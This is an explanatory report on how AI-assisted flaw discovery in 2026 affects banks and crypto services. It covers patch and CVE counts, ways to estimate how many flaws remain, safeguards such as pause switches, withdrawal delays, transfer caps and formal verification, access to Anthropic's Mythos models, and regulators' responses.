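Software makers can try to slow attackers by saying little about a flaw at first. Google fixed 229 flaws in Chrome on 1 December and withheld some technical details until more people had updated, according to PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws* (2026). But this helps less if attackers can work out the details from the program itself.

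Evidence is mixed on how often attackers exploit flaws before defenders can fix them. iProfesional's *Microsoft simuló un ciberataque y detalló qué amenazas marcarán 2027* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that the median time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation has fallen below 24 hours. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, the IMF found that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, up 20 percentage points from a year earlier, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before someone exploited it. But The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reported at the end of August that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly published flaws.

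These findings are compatible, because Microsoft's median and the IMF's percentage cover only flaws that someone exploited, and criminals never use most flaws. The IMF's figure suggests that attackers increasingly exploit flaws before a fix exists, which is harder to reconcile with Childs's view, but Childs was writing about Microsoft's products in one month. If the IMF is right, installing fixes quickly won't protect the first victims, though it still protects everyone the attackers haven't reached yet.

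### What the counts show

Software makers have fixed far more flaws since Anthropic announced Mythos. Most available counts are based on CVEs, the identifiers that the public catalogue assigns to software flaws.

| Count | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Security fixes in Firefox, per month | Before the Mythos announcement | Six times as many |
| Critical CVEs, per day | 10 (2022–25) | Almost 20 (1 April to 18 May 2026) |
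| All CVEs, per month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) |
| Flaws fixed in Microsoft's monthly update | Nearly 200 (June 2026, a record then) | 1,411 (October 2026) |

The first two rows come from Aldasoro and colleagues, who warn that the number of CVEs also depends on how much software exists and how many people study it. The number of critical CVEs was already rising before 2026, from about seven a day in 2018–21. Xataka attributes the monthly totals to Google and adds that AI can't explain the whole increase.

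Microsoft's October update fixed more flaws than all its 2025 updates combined, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026), which attributes the surge to Microsoft's use of AI. That month Microsoft gave details of 140 Windows flaws that AI had helped it find, too few to explain the increase. Outside researchers, many of whom also use AI, must have found some of the others, and Microsoft may not have listed all the flaws it found itself.

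None of these counts shows whether defenders are winning, because they don't tell us how many flaws remain. Finding 1,000 flaws is excellent progress if the software had 1,100, but not if it had 100,000. The number of flaws that two separate teams both find is more informative. Suppose one team finds 80 flaws in a program, another finds 50, and *m* flaws are on both lists. If the teams searched independently, the program's total is roughly:

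80 × 50 ÷ *m*

If 40 flaws are on both lists, the total number of flaws is about 100, and the teams have found 90 of them. If only four flaws are on both lists, the total is about 1,000, and the teams have missed more than 870.

AI models that learned from similar data probably find the same easy flaws, so this method would underestimate the total. But if a bank's models find many of the same flaws as criminals' models, the bank still benefits, because it can fix the ones that criminals are most likely to use.

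Public counts also omit most of the flaws that AI has found. Xataka reports that the companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected defenders access to Mythos, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Even at August's rate, the public catalogue would have gained only about 43,000 flaws in four months. At least two-thirds of the flaws these companies found were therefore missing from it, presumably because they are in companies' private software or nobody has fixed them yet.

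A larger count of flaws doesn't mean a bank has proportionally more work to do, because one update can fix hundreds of them. Help Net Security reports that by early December 2026, the year's count of published flaws (CVEs) was already 114% higher than the total for all of 2025, while the number of updates in the catalogue of Ivanti, which sells update-management software, had risen by only 22%. Exploits had risen by 70%, so attackers were using more flaws in total, though a smaller share of the known ones.

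### Old bank systems and unchangeable contracts

A bank can change its own software, but often slowly. Its systems combine open-source code, suppliers' products, cloud services and old programs that few current employees understand. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) quotes Allison Sagraves, formerly chief data officer of the American bank M&T, as saying that most institutions have nobody clearly responsible for how quickly a flaw gets fixed. Staff may also have only a few hours a week when they can safely restart a program that settles payments all day.

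While the bank waits, it can disconnect a vulnerable system from the internet, block a suspicious kind of message, or stop one type of payment. These measures make the flaw harder to reach but don't remove it.

The owners of a smart contract may be unable to change its code. Developers often avoid this problem by splitting the program into two contracts. Customers send transactions to the first contract, which never changes. It forwards them to the second, which contains the rules. An administrator can then fix a flaw by pointing the first contract to a new version of the second.

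This ability is also a risk. A thief who gains the administrator's powers can install his own rules, much as Drift's thieves took over its settings. An honest administrator can also introduce a flaw by mistake. In June 2022, a routine update to Nomad, a bridge, made it accept forged messages. A thief exploited the mistake that August, hundreds of people copied him, and together they took about $190 million. A contract that nobody can change avoids both risks, but any flaw in it can't be fixed.

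A smart contract fix, when it works, is faster than a bank's because one transaction can replace the code for every customer at once. But other people's copies of the contract may still contain the old code, and thieves can learn from the public fix what to look for in them.

### Pauses, delays, caps and proofs

A *pause switch* lets a chosen person or program stop a contract from paying out. It can prevent further thefts, but it can't undo one completed in a single transaction. Deciding when to use it is difficult. Suppose software checks 100,000 withdrawals a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, which is ten false alarms a day. If each one pauses the service for half an hour, customers can't get their money for up to five hours a day. If a person checks each alarm before pausing the service, a thief has more time to steal.

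The switch can be safer if its holder can only stop payments, not restart them or move money. The service can then let several people use it independently, because a thief who deceives one of them can't use the switch to steal money. The thief could still shut the service down, though, and borrowers might lose their collateral if prices fell while they couldn't repay.

A withdrawal delay gives people time to notice a theft before the money leaves. Some networks built on top of Ethereum make customers wait about a week to withdraw to Ethereum. Customers dislike waiting, so companies offer to pay them immediately for a fee and collect the money later. A thief could use such a company too, and the company would bear the loss if the network then cancelled the withdrawal.

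Delays can also apply to changes in a contract's rules, and one might have saved Drift. But a delay also slows urgent repairs. In September 2021 an update to the lending service Compound made it hand out too many reward tokens. A fix needed about a week of voting and waiting, and in the meantime users claimed tokens worth tens of millions of dollars. The proposed fix was public during the wait, so anyone could learn about the flaw by reading it. A service with both a delay and a pause switch can stop payments until the fix takes effect.

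A *transfer cap* limits the loss even if nobody understands the attack. Suppose a contract holds $100 million and pays out no more than $2 million an hour. If the team takes three hours to stop a theft, it loses about $6 million instead of everything. But honest customers would need 50 hours to withdraw all their money in an emergency, and those at the back of the queue might get nothing. A large depositor could also use up the hourly limit on purpose to keep others from withdrawing.

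*Formal verification* can prove that a program obeys a rule such as "no customer can withdraw more than she deposited" in every possible case, whereas ordinary testing checks only the cases somebody tries.

A proof is only as good as the rule and the assumptions behind it. A lending service could prove that it never lends more than 70% of the value of a borrower's collateral and still lose money if its price source is wrong or the collateral turns out to be worthless. Aave's losses after the KelpDAO theft were of this kind.

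Proofs have also taken a lot of labour. Researchers needed about 20 person-years, including the time to build their tools, to verify seL4, an operating system core of fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI could probably help defenders most by writing such proofs, because a simple program can check them without a person reading them and will reject any proof that contains a wrong step. People would still have to choose the right rules, but most of the labour is in the proof. Attackers gain nothing comparable, because a correct proof rules out a whole class of attacks however capable the attacker's model is.

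### Who gets the strongest models

JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic named when it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. Sims, Azhar and Bautzer (2026), in *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, cite a source who said Bank of America had also been part of it from the start. The chief executives of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley soon said their banks had access, and a source said Citigroup did too. Some banks without access asked whether JPMorgan had received an unfair advantage.

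In April, senior European bankers and regulators knew of no European financial institution that had access. Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank, said everyone was trying to get it, but he thought the limits were right for now. At the end of May, Bailey said British banks still hadn't arranged access.

The problem grew worse in June, when the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using the newer Mythos 5 and its restricted version, Fable 5. Kutler and Weldon report that Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. A European bank that relied on Mythos 5 for its defence would have lost it overnight because of a decision its own government had no part in.

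Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) argues that firms outside the United States need access to Glasswing or something similar, because an attack that starts at an unprotected bank can spread to others. It adds that the specialists who stage mock attacks on banks need tools as good as a real attacker's. The Swedish site Realtid (2026) reported in the summer that European banks were in practice still outside Glasswing. According to Vesti.bg, they feared in October that American banks would also be first to test the next models.

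European banks benefited somewhat from Glasswing without joining it. Many of them use the same operating systems, browsers and open-source programs as the companies that did join, so they receive the same fixes. But they had no way to use Mythos on their own code, which outsiders can't check for them. That code includes the old core systems that AI may soon make much easier to attack.

The head start was short. Mythos appeared on 7 April, and by 30 April AISI had tested GPT-5.5, which did about as well. By early July, according to Kutler and Weldon, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai was said to rival Fable 5, although that claim needs independent testing. Banks that take months to replace a vulnerable system couldn't have done so in the weeks before comparable models appeared.

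Restricting access still makes sense if it keeps criminals out for longer than defenders. A criminal has to steal access, deceive the AI company or wait for a model with weaker safeguards, while a bank can apply for access. The bank's advantage shrinks the longer approval takes, and a bank that never gets approval has no advantage.

### What supervisors ask of banks

Supervisors have mostly told banks to take familiar security measures faster. *When machines attack*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, finds that financial authorities are strengthening existing cyber risk rules instead of writing separate ones for AI.

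The most detailed request came from the European Central Bank on 7 July. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), the chair of its supervisory board, Claudia Buch, told banks' chief executives to submit an action plan by 31 October. Realtid puts the number of banks at about 110. Each plan had to state who was responsible, what resources they would have and when they would finish.

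The letter's short-term priorities are to install fixes faster, watch networks more closely, and check that suppliers can keep up. Buch asks banks to start with anything that can be reached from the internet. Over the longer term, banks should replace outdated technology, or protect it better where they can't. They should also divide their networks into sections, because a prudent bank "assumes that perimeter defences will be breached". Buch also wants banks to practise for fast attacks on many systems at once, and to share what they learn about threats.

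The European Central Bank also postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February so that banks' technical staff could spend the time on security. This is a small concession, but it directly addresses the shortage of people.

The October deadline applied only to submitting the plans. Portfolio points out that the deadline's passing doesn't show that every bank submitted a plan, let alone carried it out. Four days after the deadline, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa announced the theft in which attackers had entered through a supplier's platform. The theft suggests that supplier checks belonged among the urgent tasks, but it doesn't show that the plans were bad, since nobody could have fixed such weaknesses in four days.

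On the day of Buch's letter, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, published a warning about the strongest AI models. CMS's *ESRB* reports that the board had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June.

FSB staff summarise Bailey's August letter to the G20's finance ministers as a call for countries to support the safe release of AI models "as a priority", and for banks to make sure that they and their shared suppliers can recover from an attack. The Record quotes him asking that institutions be able to restore important systems from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed. He also asked them to prepare for attacks that disrupt several firms at once.

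British supervisors have encouraged the largest banks to explore recovery systems that are completely independent of their main technology, according to Vesti.bg, which relays a Reuters report from October. If an intruder compromised the main system, the bank could switch to the other. The Record describes the kind of disaster they have in mind, a scenario in Britain's National Risk Register in which an attacker overwrites the data on a financial institution's hard drives and repairs take years. A second system is expensive to build and maintain, and the authorities plan to work with the banks on it instead of requiring it.

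A separate system is useful only if it is independent of the first. If the same staff accounts control both, or both receive the same faulty update, one attack can disable both. The systems also need to share customers' balances without copying an intruder's changes to them, which is probably the hardest part of the design.

American regulators have focused on the AI that banks use themselves. Vesti.bg reports that the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have asked banks of all sizes whether they use Chinese AI technology, what limits they place on AI agents, whether people still take part in important decisions, and how the bank can stop an agent. The agencies were still gathering information and hadn't imposed any requirements. Later that month, thieves used one of Binance's internal AI tools to move through its network,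 an example of why limits on AI agents matter.

### Preventing theft and limiting damage

The measures that supervisors and crypto firms are adopting do very different things, and some of them don't affect theft at all.

| Measure | Effect on a theft | Effect on an attack that stops payments |
|---|---|---|
| Installing fixes faster | Prevents some break-ins | Prevents some break-ins, but can cause outages |
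| Dividing a network into sections | Makes the payment systems harder to reach | Limits how far the damage spreads |
| Restricting a firm's own AI agents | Gives an intruder less to misuse | Gives an intruder less to misuse |
| Formal verification | Rules out particular flaws | Rules out particular flaws |
| Transfer cap | Limits the loss | None |
| Withdrawal delay | Prevents the loss if someone notices in time | None |
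| Pause switch | Prevents further losses | None, and an attacker may trigger it |
| Independent recovery system | None | Shortens the outage |

Supervisors most stress fixing software flaws faster, but many attacks don't need a flaw. Microsoft found that about 30% of intrusions begin with a deceived user and 20% with a compromised account, iProfesional reports. Fixing software might therefore prevent at most half of intrusions at the first step, although it can also stop an intruder from getting further. The thieves in the Binance case got in by persuading an engineer to run a program, which no software update would have prevented.

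Defenders have made progress with login checks. Microsoft recorded 26% fewer attacks on passwords than a year earlier, as more organisations adopted passkeys and multi-factor authentication. But criminals have adapted, and nearly 45% of the deception techniques Microsoft detected could capture a logged-in session, which gets around many of these checks.

Caps and delays are the most reliable protection against a better attacker because they work the same way whether the attacker used a zero-day, a stolen key or a deceived employee. They also inconvenience customers most obviously, which gives firms a reason to weaken them if they compete on speed, as do banks that offer instant payments of up to $10 million and exchanges that promise immediate withdrawals.

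Supervisors' interest in recovery makes sense because their purpose is to keep the financial system working. A single theft rarely threatens that, but a week without payments might. Recovery won't help a bank get stolen money back, however. If a thief sends €100 million to another bank and the victim bank then restores its records from the night before, its books will show the money again, but its account at the central bank will still be €100 million short.
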